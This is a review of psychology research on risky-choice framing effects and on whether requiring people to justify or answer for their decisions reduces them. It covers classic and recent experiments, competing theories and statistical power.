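# Does having to justify a decision protect it from framing effects?

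## Framing effects and accountability: the terms and how they are measured

A framing effect is a difference in choices caused by describing the same options in different but equivalent words. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s, mostly with problems that present outcomes either as gains (lives saved, money won) or as losses (lives or money lost). Research on accountability examines how people judge and choose when they expect that they may have to justify a decision to someone. Organisations often ask people to record their reasons or answer for their choices, hoping for more careful decisions, and they could ask the same of a person who must approve a plan before an AI system carries it out. If this requirement made choices depend less on wording, it would be an easy safeguard to adopt. Testing this requires a measure of the framing effect, a way to tell when that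 effect has changed, and a clear idea of what participants had to do when asked to justify their choices.

### The disease problem

Most of the relevant experiments use or adapt a single problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the gain frame, and another of 155 read the loss frame.

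| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are (28%) |
| Loss frame | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain options describe the same outcome. The two gambles also describe the same lottery. Within each frame, the options have the same expected value, since a one-third chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths means 400 deaths on average. A student can therefore sensibly choose the certain option because they dislike gambling with lives, or the gamble because they cannot accept certain deaths. But it is inconsistent to prefer one programme under the first description and the other under the second. This violates what decision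 theorists call description invariance, the principle that preferences between options should not depend on how they are described.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, which they treat as neutral. Someone who reads the "saved" wording starts from all 600 people dying and counts each survivor as a gain, while someone who reads the "die" wording starts from everyone living and counts each death as a loss. Each additional life gained or lost matters less than the one before, so the first 200 lives matter more than the next 200. This makes people risk-averse in the gain frame, where they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value, and risk-seeking in the loss frame, where they prefer the gamble.

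*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a formula for the value curve that shows why the frame changes the choice. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory, the subjective value of a gain is the gain raised to the power 0.88. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106 units, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93 (a third of 278), so the theory predicts that people choose the certain option. For losses, 400 certain deaths count as about −195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as about −186, so it predicts that they choose the gamble. The theory also gives losses roughly twice the weight of equal gains, but this does not affect the choice in the loss frame because it multiplies both options equally. People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities, which likewise favors the certain option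 for gains and the gamble for losses.

Fuzzy-trace theory offers an alternative to prospect theory. It holds that people reduce the numbers to their gist, so they prefer "some people will be saved" to "some or none will be saved", but prefer "some or none will die" to "some will die". Kühberger doubts that any one mechanism produces the whole effect. Researchers can measure the effect without knowing which explanation is right.

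### Measuring a framing effect

The framing effect is the share of people who choose the gamble in the loss frame minus the share who choose it in the gain frame. For the 1981 students it was 78 minus 28, or 50 percentage points. Some researchers have applied a stricter test, which requires a majority to take the certain option in the gain frame and a majority to take the gamble in the loss frame. Kühberger shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose 30 people see each frame, and 10 choose the certain gain but only 3 choose the certain loss. The gamble's share is 67% in the gain frame and 90% in the loss frame. Wording has moved choices by 23 points, but the stricter test finds no framing effect for gains because most people gambled in both frames. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, argue for judging by the change in shares, whether or not it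 crosses the 50% line. They are right for this report's purpose, because a requirement to justify choices is a useful protection against framing if it shrinks the influence of wording, wherever the majority lies.

In a between-subjects design, like the one of 1981, each person sees one frame and the researcher compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both frames, usually with other tasks in between, and the researcher counts preference reversals, where someone takes the certain option in one frame and the gamble in the other. Counting reversals can make people look resistant to framing even when comparing groups shows an effect, so the second design is not simply a more sensitive version of the first. In their second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both frames of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with the programmes renamed to make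 the repetition less obvious. Of these students, 72% chose the same option both times. But on the first version they saw, 25% of those who read about lives saved chose the gamble, against 57% of those who read about lives lost, a framing effect of 32 percentage points.

Both results can hold because consistency depends on how a person's two answers compare. A student who picks the certain programme because it "saves" 200 people, and later recognises the problem and picks it again, counts as consistent, although the first description may have determined both answers. The same study included a questionnaire on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Students who scored high were more often consistent across frames than students who scored low (79% against 65%), but framing affected their first answers just as much. A within-subjects experiment therefore largely tests whether people notice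 that two descriptions match and act on it, while a between-subjects experiment tests how much a single description influences them. The between-subjects design is closer to the situation of anyone who must accept or reject a proposal in the one wording its author chose. It also hides the error, because each choice is defensible on its own and only comparing the groups shows that the wording made a difference.

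### How solid the effect is

Few findings in psychology have held up as well as the framing effect, though it is usually about half as large as in the 1981 study. Kühberger's review collects several estimates, most of them in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between groups divided by the spread within them. A 2018 meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results put the effect at 0.52. The Many Labs project, which pooled the results from every participating laboratory, positive or not, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about 0.61 on a closely related scale. A pooled analysis of more than 40 studies using problems like the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 points. Another large project varied the topic, numbers, probabilities and layout, and still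 found an average gap of about 26 points.

These figures concern risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Kühberger finds less evidence on attribute framing, in which a single feature is described positively or negatively, such as beef labelled 80% lean or 20% fat, but most of that evidence shows an effect. Kühberger finds no consistent effect for goal framing, in which a message stresses either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting.

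The effect may not show what people usually take it to show, because the two frames of the disease problem are equivalent in arithmetic but may still tell the reader different things. One reason is that the certain options are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200. "400 people will die" may likewise mean at least 400. On those readings, the certain option is better than the gamble in the gain frame and worse in the loss frame, so the usual choices are sensible. Earlier experiments seemed to support this explanation, because the effect typically vanished when researchers stated both how many people would be saved and how many would die under the certain option.

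Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, raise the broader objection that a speaker's choice of words can carry information. If people are more likely to say "saved" when they favour the certain programme, then hearing "saved" is evidence of what the speaker thinks, and a rational listener may use it. Sher and McKenzie gave participants the full facts of the disease problem, asked which programme they preferred, and had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers were equally likely to favour either programme, a listener who heard "saved" could infer about a 63% chance that the speaker favoured the certain one, and a listener who heard "die" about a 27% chance. Sher and McKenzie call their evidence on risky choice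 preliminary.

The best current test of the incomplete-description explanation comes from DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*. The study is a larger replication of a 2024 experiment in which a framing effect survived complete descriptions, but which had only 97 participants. DeKay recruited 1,943 American adults through an online panel, using quotas that brought the sample close to the census on most characteristics, though it had too many graduates. The final sample was 1,697, after DeKay removed duplicate or fraudulent entries and people who answered too quickly or too slowly, skipped questions or contradicted themselves. The descriptions of the certain option and the gamble could each mention only the good side, only the bad side, or both. Combining the three versions of each description with two frames gave 18 conditions.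 Each person stayed in one condition and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

With the standard descriptions, people chose the gamble 47.5% of the time in the loss frame and 23.8% in the gain frame, a framing effect of 23.7 points. Complete descriptions stated both sides of the options. In the 600-lives version, the gain frame said "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the loss frame said "200 people will not die and 400 people will die". With these descriptions, the shares were 34.9% in the loss frame and 25.0% in the gain frame. The remaining effect of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance, given the 477 people in this comparison. Nearly all of the reduction came from the loss frame, where mentioning the people who would not die made the certain option easier to accept. DeKay compared the frames in nine matched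 pairs, in which both descriptions covered the same sides of the options, and found a significant effect in seven. In mismatched pairs, the results ranged from a 71-point effect to a 41-point reversal.

On these numbers, incomplete and mismatched descriptions may account for somewhat more than half of the standard effect. They cannot account for all of it, because 10 points remain when the descriptions are complete and leave no room for an "at least" reading. DeKay's preferred explanation for the rest is that readers find a negation ("400 people will not be saved") less bad than a flat zero ("no people will be saved"). Sher and McKenzie's objection holds up better, because a writer who gives all the numbers still chooses between "saved" and "die", and a reader may draw a conclusion from that choice. DeKay's experiment was not designed to rule this out. The remaining effect shows that wording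 matters even when the facts are complete, but not that every reader who responds to it is irrational.

### When justification changes the effect

A moderator is a factor that changes the size of another factor's effect. To show that justification moderates framing, an experimenter needs four groups, so that each of two frames is tested with and without a demand for justification. Comparing the two frames gives one framing effect with the demand and one without, and moderation is the difference between these effects. The invented figures below show how easily comparing fewer groups can mislead.

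| | Gamble chosen, gain frame | Gamble chosen, loss frame | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Justification, case 1 | 45% | 75% | 30 points |
| Justification, case 2 | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

In case 1, justification raises the share of people choosing the gamble by 15 points in both frames, so the framing effect is unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the gain frame would see that share rise from 30% to 45% and might wrongly conclude that giving reasons protects people from the frame. Justification protects against framing only in case 2, where it halves the effect.

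Statisticians test for this difference as an interaction between frame and justification, and LeBoeuf and Shafir analysed their data that way. A common shortcut is to report that the framing effect was statistically significant without justification but not with it. This is weak evidence of a difference, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Testing the interaction requires many people. With 60 people in each of the four groups and shares near one half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two framing effects is about plus or minus 25 points. If the true framing effect is 24 points and having to justify the decision halves it, an experiment of this size will usually fail to detect the reduction. Narrowing the margin to 12 points takes more than 1,000 people in total.

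### Giving reasons and answering to an audience

A justification requirement is an instruction to state reasons for a choice, whether or not anyone will question them. LeBoeuf and Shafir used a minimal version, asking participants to name the option they preferred and "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone else, in writing or otherwise. The two overlap in practice, because a participant who writes a rationale knows that a researcher will probably read it. But an unseen reader who never replies puts much less pressure on the participant than someone they have to face in person.

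Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, created the stronger kind of accountability. Their 325 participants gave opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. One group was promised complete anonymity. The accountable groups signed their names and learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some heard nothing about their partner's politics, while others heard that the partner was consistently liberal or conservative. This difference matters because people who know their audience's views can simply say what it wants to hear.

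Tetlock and Mellers (2011) treat accountability in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* as a set of variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Much of the research concerns the "for what". Under process accountability people answer for how they decided, and under outcome accountability for how the decision turned out. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* that laboratory versions of process accountability are usually loose. Participants learn only that researchers will judge the quality of their rationales, not what counts as quality. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) argue in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that this poorly matches real organisations, where people mostly know which procedures their superiors approve of. They add that a word or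 two can turn a polite request to explain into an order, or friendly curiosity into cross-examination. Outcome accountability is poorly suited to the disease problem because the decision has no outcome unless the experimenter invents one.

Accountability also varies in timing. It is pre-decisional if people learn before forming a view that they will have to justify it, and post-decisional if they learn this after committing themselves. Experimenters can separately vary when people write down their thoughts. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, all the accountable participants knew from the start that they would face a partner, but half listed their thoughts before taking a stand and half afterwards. This design shows how commitment affects the thinking of people who already expect to be questioned, but not what happens when people learn late that they must justify their view. In an interview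 with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" is the form that makes people more self-critical, and that most other forms do not improve judgment.

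## Why answering to others might weaken or strengthen a framing effect

Accountability reduces some errors of judgment other than framing and increases others. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments in which people who expected to answer for their judgments gave more realistic probabilities, flattered themselves less and paid more attention to evidence against their own hypotheses. In other experiments they list, accountability made people more averse to risk, easier to distract with uninformative details and easier to persuade with plausible but faulty reasoning. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for this pattern, with different implications for framing.

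### More self-critical thinking

The most hopeful explanation is that an audience makes people think more carefully. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) propose a framework for predicting when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect or makes it worse. In a 1999 review, they had concluded that accountability produces effortful, self-critical thinking only when people learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, and don't know what the audience thinks. People must also believe that the audience is reasonably well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about how they reached their judgment than about a particular outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

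These conditions rule out easier responses, such as agreeing with the audience, defending an earlier commitment or giving an uninformed audience a weak argument. People then try to anticipate objections and look harder at evidence that does not fit their view. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, call this "preemptive self-criticism" and summarise earlier experiments in which accountability helped. Accountable people judging a legal case did not give extra weight to the evidence they saw first. Accountable people were also slower to assume that an essay revealed its writer's real opinion, and their confidence was more realistic when they predicted how others had answered a personality test.

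In all three tasks, participants already had the material they needed to correct themselves, such as the later evidence in the legal case, so reading more carefully could help. It might also help with framing. An accountable reader of the gain frame might expect someone to ask about the other 400 people, and so work out that they die. If readers of the loss frame also thought about the 200 survivors, the two groups would be considering more similar problems. On this theory, the framing effect should shrink even when each person sees only one frame.

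Outside the laboratory, people often know what their audience wants. Tetlock told Government Executive that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

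A wish to please the audience could also shrink a framing effect without making anyone think more carefully. Suppose 30% of people choose the gamble in the gain frame and 60% in the loss frame. If they all learn that their manager prefers the certain option, and they all choose it, the framing effect falls from 30 points to zero. It would return, or appear in a different decision instead, as soon as the manager's preference became unclear. An experimenter who wants to test whether accountability improves thinking therefore has to keep the audience's preference hidden.

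### Knowing which answer is right

According to the 1999 review, even ideal accountability does not reduce a bias that comes purely from ignorance of a formal decision rule. For example, someone who has never learned that small samples give more variable results is unlikely to discover this by preparing to explain an answer. They may think for longer and get better at defending the same mistake.

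Seven years before that review, the marketing researchers Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye had proposed a related theory that accountability reduces an error only if people can foresee which answer will look rational to others, or can reach the correct answer by thinking harder. In their experiments, accountability reduced the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of the money or effort already spent on it. It did not make people's preferences more consistent across different ways of eliciting them, and it left several other errors unchanged.

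The sunk-cost effect is relatively easy to recognise, because the past spending is part of the problem and many people have heard that they should ignore it. It is much harder to notice that your preferences change with how you are asked about them. For example, a person may choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. Each answer is reasonable on its own, and someone who gives only one of them has nothing to compare it with. A participant in a between-subjects framing experiment, who sees only one frame, is in the same position, so Simonson and Nye's theory gives little reason to expect accountability to help there.

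Their sunk-cost result does not extend to every kind of accountability. Tetlock and Mellers cite another 1992 study, by Simonson and Barry Staw, as evidence that accountability can make people more committed to sunk costs. Advocates of process accountability see this as a danger of judging people by outcomes, because someone who cannot back away from a bad forecast may defend it instead. Even people who know the right rule may not follow it if admitting a mistake has bad consequences for them.

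### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People may also respond to an audience by looking for the option they can most easily defend. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky argued in 1993 that people often settle difficult choices by finding a reason that favours one option, which is known as reason-based choice. Shafir gave people two options, one mediocre in several respects and the other with some very good and some very bad features. People asked to choose one tended to choose the mixed option because its good features gave them reasons to. People asked to reject one tended to reject the same option because of its bad features.

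If people already choose this way, accountability should make a ready reason more valuable, but whether it improves their choices depends on how good the reason is. Research on the decoy effect shows that people can still rely on a poor reason when they expect to justify a choice. In these studies, people choose between two options that are each better in one respect, such as a job with more interesting work and a job with better promotion prospects. Researchers then add a third option, the decoy, which is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone chooses the decoy, but adding it leads more people to choose the option that is clearly better than it. Simonson found in 1989 that this effect was larger when people expected to justify their choices to others.

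A later experiment with 242 American business students gave a less clear result. The students either chose a job for themselves or recommended a candidate for plant manager. Each of the two main options was the target for about half of the students, so the target would have received about 50% of choices if the decoy had no influence. The accountable students read that they would write a short essay explaining their decision process, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that the researchers would interview some of them. They chose the target 76% of the time, against 68% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the job task, the target's share did not increase (70% against 71%). In the hiring task, it rose from 66% to 83%, but with only about 40 people in each group, this too could be due to chance. Accountability did not reduce the decoy effect, and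 may or may not have increased it.

The students' written explanations suggest why. Of the accountable students, 38% pointed out that the decoy was worse than the target, compared with 15% of the control group. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 53 students who made this point chose the target, while 98 of the other 189 did. The point is true and easy to defend, but it is no reason to prefer the target to the competing option. The explanations are imperfect evidence, because students wrote them after choosing, and accountable students wrote more, so they had more chances to mention any given point.

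This experiment is a weak test of the theory that accountability makes people more self-critical. Only 49% of the accountable students said they expected to explain their decision, compared with 20% of the control group, and the accountable students reported hardly any more effort than the control group. A third group, warned that they might regret their choice, did report more effort than the control group and chose the target only 41% of the time. Students could therefore resist the decoy when something made them examine their reasons, but expecting an evaluator did not have this effect.

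A frame can supply an easy reason in the same way. A person who reads that 200 people "will be saved" can defend the certain programme by saying that it guarantees some lives, whereas the gamble may save nobody. A person who reads that 400 people "will die" can defend the gamble by saying that they refused to condemn 400 people when there was a chance of saving everyone. Either person could give their reason to a critical audience without embarrassment, but each reason comes from the wording they happened to see. If accountability makes people rely more on such reasons, the framing effect should stay the same or grow.

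Some research on attitudes to risk also suggests that accountability could strengthen a framing effect. Several experiments have found that accountability makes cautious people more cautious and risk-takers more willing to take risks. Since the gain frame encourages caution and the loss frame encourages risk-taking, accountability could push the two groups' choices further apart. But in some of the experiments that Tetlock and Mellers list, accountability made everyone more cautious. In that case, the gamble would lose support in both frames, and the difference between them might not change.

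The prediction also depends on which objections people foresee. Someone who expects the question "What about the other 400?" may realise that a reason based on the 200 survivors is incomplete. Reason-based choice and self-critical thinking then lead to the same result. Their results differ when the frame supplies a reason that sounds good enough to stop people looking further.

### Using too much of the information

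More thought can make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens people's response to relevant information. They asked 160 students to predict another student's grade average. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned facts that at least 80% of an earlier group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Before seeing any evidence, the accountable students were told to expect a taped interview about how they used the information. The others were promised complete confidentiality.

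The students were told that the average grade was roughly 3.0, and the irrelevant facts moved their predictions closer to it. Among students who did not expect an interview, the distance from 3.0 fell from 0.58 to 0.32 grade points. Among those who did, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so the irrelevant facts had about twice as much influence on them. Each of these four groups had only 20 students, but a second task, about whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, showed the same pattern.

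Tetlock and Boettger's results count against one explanation they considered, that accountable students were merely avoiding extreme answers that would be hard to defend. When the extra facts were relevant and supported the first fact, accountable students made more extreme predictions than other students (0.78 points from the average, compared with 0.67). They seem to have used all the information more, useful or not. Their written thoughts were also more complex, and some of their inferences were far-fetched. One student thought that because Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, he was probably emotionally unstable and so had poor grades.

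If accountable people look for meaning in every detail, they may also read more into the choice between "saved" and "die". The framing effect would then grow because they thought harder. Other researchers have developed this possibility into a theory that effortful thinking strengthens framing. The evidence from dilution is indirect, since Robert's tennis is an extra fact, whereas a frame is a way of stating the main fact. But it shows that more complex thinking does not always help people ignore what should not matter.

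It is debatable whether this is an error. In conversation, people assume that others tell them things for a reason, so the students could reasonably suppose the experimenters had included the facts about Robert because they were useful. Tetlock and Boettger accept that this may explain part of their result, although they had told the students that the information might not help and that they could simply predict the average. Sher and McKenzie raise a similar objection about framing, and an accountable listener might search harder for clues to what the speaker prefers. A larger framing effect would still mean that the speaker's wording had more influence, even if the listener had a sensible reason for responding to it.

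### What a person can notice in a single frame

A person who sees only one frame of the disease problem has no sign that anything needs correcting, because the inconsistency shows only when researchers compare the two groups. Most people would probably agree that the same outcomes deserve the same choice, but a single frame gives them no occasion to apply that principle. LeBoeuf and Shafir's results fit this account, since enjoying effortful thinking did not protect students from the first frame they saw. But enjoying such thinking is different from expecting to justify a choice to others, so the results do not settle what accountability would do.

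An experiment on impatience and caution tested whether having to justify a choice works better when people also get a sign that something is wrong. The participants were 118 students of accounting, finance and management at the University of Ljubljana. In some choices, they could take a smaller sum at once or wait between a month and a year for 40 euros. In others, they could take a smaller certain sum or a 60% to 95% chance of 40 euros. They first chose on the understanding that their answers were anonymous, then chose again and had to write a clear justification to the supervisor of the experiment. For the second round, 55 of them also saw the rate of return that their earlier choices implied. For example, a student who had taken 26 euros rather than wait a month for 40 learned that this meant demanding a 53.8% return for a month's wait.

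Having to write a justification made no detectable difference to the 63 students who did not see these rates. They mostly defended their existing preferences, and one wrote that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush". The students who saw the rates became significantly less impatient and less averse to risk. In the second round, they were also significantly more patient and more willing to take risks than the students who had not seen the rates. But everyone who saw the rates also had to justify their choices, so the rates alone might have produced the whole improvement. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that requiring a justification is enough, but it does not show that the requirement adds anything to showing people a good cue.

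In the disease problem, the obvious cue is the missing half of the description. DeKay's complete descriptions supplied it without making anyone accountable, and removed somewhat more than half of the framing effect. If accountability made every reader self-critical enough to work out the missing half unprompted, and this worked as well as reading it, the effect would shrink by about as much. Readers who also wrote out the problem in the opposite frame might do better still. Both steps need only simple arithmetic, but it is uncertain whether expecting an audience would make people think of taking them.

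Simonson and Nye's theory therefore seems the safest starting point for people who see only one frame, and it predicts that having to justify a decision gives them little protection. It allows for more protection when people see both frames, because they can then notice that the frames describe the same choice and expect others to find choosing differently between them irrational. Each theory rules out a result that at least one of the others allows, so experiments can distinguish between them.

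| Theory | Prediction about framing | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-critical thinking | A smaller effect, even with one frame, if people know beforehand that they must answer to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know | Such an audience makes thinking more self-critical, but the effect does not shrink |
| Recognisable right answer | No reduction with one frame and no cue; fewer preference reversals when people see both frames | The effect shrinks among people who see one frame and get no cue |
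| Most defensible reason | The same or a larger effect, with people giving reasons that echo the frame | People rely more on the frame's reasons, but wording affects their choices less |
| Using too much information | A larger effect, especially among people whose thinking becomes more complex | People whose thinking becomes more complex respond less to the frame |
| Pleasing the audience | Choices in both frames move towards the option that the audience prefers | People know what the audience prefers, but their choices do not move towards it |

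## Experiments that ask people to write down their reasons

The mildest justification requirement is a line on a questionnaire asking people to explain their choice. Nobody questions the explanation afterwards, so these experiments come close to isolating the effect of putting reasons into words. The handful of experiments available by the late 1990s had conflicting results, but many psychologists thought the question was settled. LeBoeuf and Shafir quote Stanovich and West, who wrote in 1998 that researchers had already demonstrated that having to give a rationale reduces framing effects.

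### The early experiments

Two of the earliest experiments, by Fagley and Miller in 1987 and by Levin and Chapman in a 1990 study of decisions about AIDS treatment, asked every participant for a justification. They could not have detected whether giving reasons reduces framing effects, because they had no group that chose without giving them. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that framing effects remained in both experiments, but *Framing Effects Dynamics and Task Domains* reports that the 1987 participants showed none on a problem about lives threatened by cancer. Levin and Chapman's result does show that people can give reasons and still be influenced by the frame.

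Miller and Fagley added the missing comparison in 1991 by asking only half of their participants to give a rationale. Participants read one frame of the disease problem and of several other risky choices, some of them about money. Woodhead (2006) reports in a master's thesis that reviews this research, *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*, that the study used six problems and that participants gave their rationale before making a final choice. The frame had a significant effect only on people who gave no rationale, so justification appeared to protect against framing.

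LeBoeuf and Shafir examined the problems one by one and found less consistent results. Two problems produced a framing effect only among people who gave no rationale. A third produced one only among people who gave a rationale, so giving reasons seems, if anything, to have made people more responsive to its wording. Several other problems produced no effect in either group, so there was no effect for a rationale to reduce.

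Takemura then published two experiments, a year apart, that seem to contradict each other. In the 1994 experiment, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 experiment, 54% of those who justified their choices took the gamble in the gain frame and 81% took it in the loss frame. Whether that difference counts as a framing effect is disputed. Takemura used a stricter test, which requires the majority to switch between frames, and the result does not meet it because most people preferred the gamble in both. This test makes some sense if the aim is to test prospect theory, which predicts that people will avoid risk in the gain frame, since a group in which 54% gamble is not avoiding risk.

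LeBoeuf and Shafir recommend judging a framing effect by the change in shares, which is 27 points in the 1993 figures. They add that cutting a majority from 81% to 54% is arguably more impressive than moving a nearly even split from 55% to 45%. An effect of 27 points is about the usual size, so the 1993 figures give no sign that justification protected anyone. Only a comparison with people who gave no reasons could show whether justification had shrunk an even larger effect.

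### Writing a memo before choosing

Sieck and Yates found the most encouraging result of this period at the University of Michigan in 1997. One group wrote about their decision before making it, a second knew they would write about it afterwards, and a control group wrote nothing. Sieck's later article for general readers, *A Simple Way to Make Good Decisions*, gives the writers' instructions, which begin "Write a memo to yourself." Writers are then told to give the best arguments for the option they plan to choose, compared with the alternatives, and to explain why choosing it is the smart thing to do.

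According to Woodhead, the framing effect on the disease problem disappeared in the group that wrote first and remained in the other two. If so, writing the argument helped, but merely expecting to write one did not. On a second problem, about a scholarship, a framing effect remained in all three groups.

LeBoeuf and Shafir dispute how much even the first result shows. The participants who wrote had to spend 50 minutes on the problem before choosing. They may have thought of the outcomes in other ways, as Sieck and Yates hoped, or they may have been distracted and forgotten the original wording. An experimenter would need another group that waited just as long without writing to distinguish between these explanations.

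Writing down reasons may have weakened the framing effect, but on these figures it did not remove it. Among people who gave a rationale for the disease problem, preference for the certain option still differed by 18 points between the frames, in the usual direction. Sieck and Yates did not report whether this difference was statistically significant. An experiment needs about 120 people in each frame to detect an 18-point gap four times out of five. In a smaller experiment, an effect not far below the usual size can fail to reach significance.

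Writing also made people more confident that they had chosen well. Sieck presents this as a second benefit, because people are most likely to write about decisions on which they feel torn. But the instructions may have produced some of the confidence. Writing a memo that makes the best case for the option you already plan to choose is a form of bolstering, which is looking for arguments to defend a position already taken. It would make people surer of the certain programme in the gain frame and of the gamble in the loss frame. Since 18 points of the framing effect remained, some of the writers had become more confident in a choice they made because of the wording.

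### Seven problems and 365 students

LeBoeuf and Shafir suspected that earlier results differed partly because each experimenter had used only one or two problems, so they used seven. They tested 365 Princeton undergraduates, not all of whom received every problem. Half had to give a brief rationale for each answer, and the other half only marked the option they preferred. Each student saw any given problem in only one frame. The students also completed the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

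The first problem was the disease problem. In the second, people chose between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500, and the sum they started with made these amounts look like either gains or losses. In the third, people decided whether to buy a $20 theatre ticket after losing either a $20 note or a ticket of the same price. The fourth was a vote between two candidates whose policies stayed the same while the status quo changed. The fifth was a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, with survival rates in one frame and death rates in the other. The last two were about fairness. One described the same fall in real wages as a pay cut or as a pay rise smaller than inflation, and the other described a tax rule for families as a benefit for having more children or a surcharge for having fewer. LeBoeuf and Shafir acknowledge that the ticket and candidate problems change slightly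 more than the wording.

The frame strongly affected the answers to all seven problems. To find out what changed these effects, LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests for interactions, four on each problem, and only one was significant. It was in the choice between surgery and radiation, where the frame had no significant effect on students who simply chose but a clear effect on those who explained their choice.

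LeBoeuf and Shafir attach little importance to this result, since 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce one or two false positives. But the evidence is a little narrower than the count of 28 suggests, because only seven of the tests are directly about whether justification changes the framing effect. Seven others are about whether enjoyment of thinking changes it, seven are about whether it depends on the combination of the two, and seven do not involve the frame at all. One test of the combination, on the candidates, came close to significance. Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the framing effect among students who enjoyed thinking less and weaken it among those who enjoyed it more. With so many tests, this could easily be chance too.

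Having to explain their vote affected students' choices but did not make those choices depend less on the frame. Students who had to explain chose Carl 40% of the time, compared with 56% for those who did not, a statistically significant difference. This suggests that they gave the request some thought rather than writing down just anything.

The questionnaire on thinking might also have been a poor measure, though there is some evidence against this in the second study, where nobody had to justify their answers. Students who enjoyed thinking were influenced by the first frame of the disease problem as much as the others were, but they were more consistent across its two frames. The pattern was the same for the candidate problem. Students saw its two frames about 25 minutes apart, with the candidates renamed, and 68% of those who enjoyed thinking gave consistent answers, compared with 56%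 of the others. Across both problems, 52% of the first group and 33% of the second were fully consistent, so the questionnaire did measure a real difference between people. But on the first version of the candidate problem, 63% voted for Carl when he represented the status quo and 47% when he did not, and enjoyment of thinking made no difference to this gap.

The advantage in consistency depends on noticing that the two problems match. In a 2002 experiment, Levin and colleagues presented the two frames a week apart and found that people who enjoyed thinking were no more consistent than others, as Simonson and Nye's theory predicts.

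### What the null results can rule out

A failure to find a reduction means little if the experiment would probably have missed one. Suppose that 30% of people take the gamble in the gain frame and 70% in the loss frame, and that giving reasons changes these shares to 40% and 60%. The framing effect then falls from 40 points to 20. The number of people needed in each of the four groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] ÷ (change in the framing effect)²

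Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the change, and p is the share taking the gamble in each group. The sum is 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.90, so n is 7.84 × 0.90 ÷ 0.04, or about 176, and the whole experiment needs about 700 people. This assumes an unusually large framing effect. Detecting a halving of a more typical 24-point effect would take about 525 people in each group, or 2,100 in all.

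LeBoeuf and Shafir had 234 answers to the disease problem, about 58 per group, and no problem had more than about 91 per group. Their published statistics allow a rough calculation of the smallest change in the framing effect that they could have detected with each problem. The difference between two framing effects, each measured on half the sample, has about twice the margin of error of the overall framing effect. The last two columns of the table use this relation and assume that people who gave no reasons showed an effect as large as the overall one.

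| Problem | People | Answers in each frame | Chance of detecting complete removal | Chance of detecting a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 234 | Chose the gamble: 28% (gain), 68% (loss) | 91% | 38% |
| Certain $400 or a gamble | 333 | Chose the gamble: 28% (gain), 57% (loss) | 79% | 28% |
| Theatre ticket | 230 | Would buy a ticket: 63% (lost ticket), 83% (lost cash) | 42% | 14% |
| Two candidates | 363 | Voted for Carl: 39% (Frank is the status quo), 57% (Carl is) | 41% | 14% |
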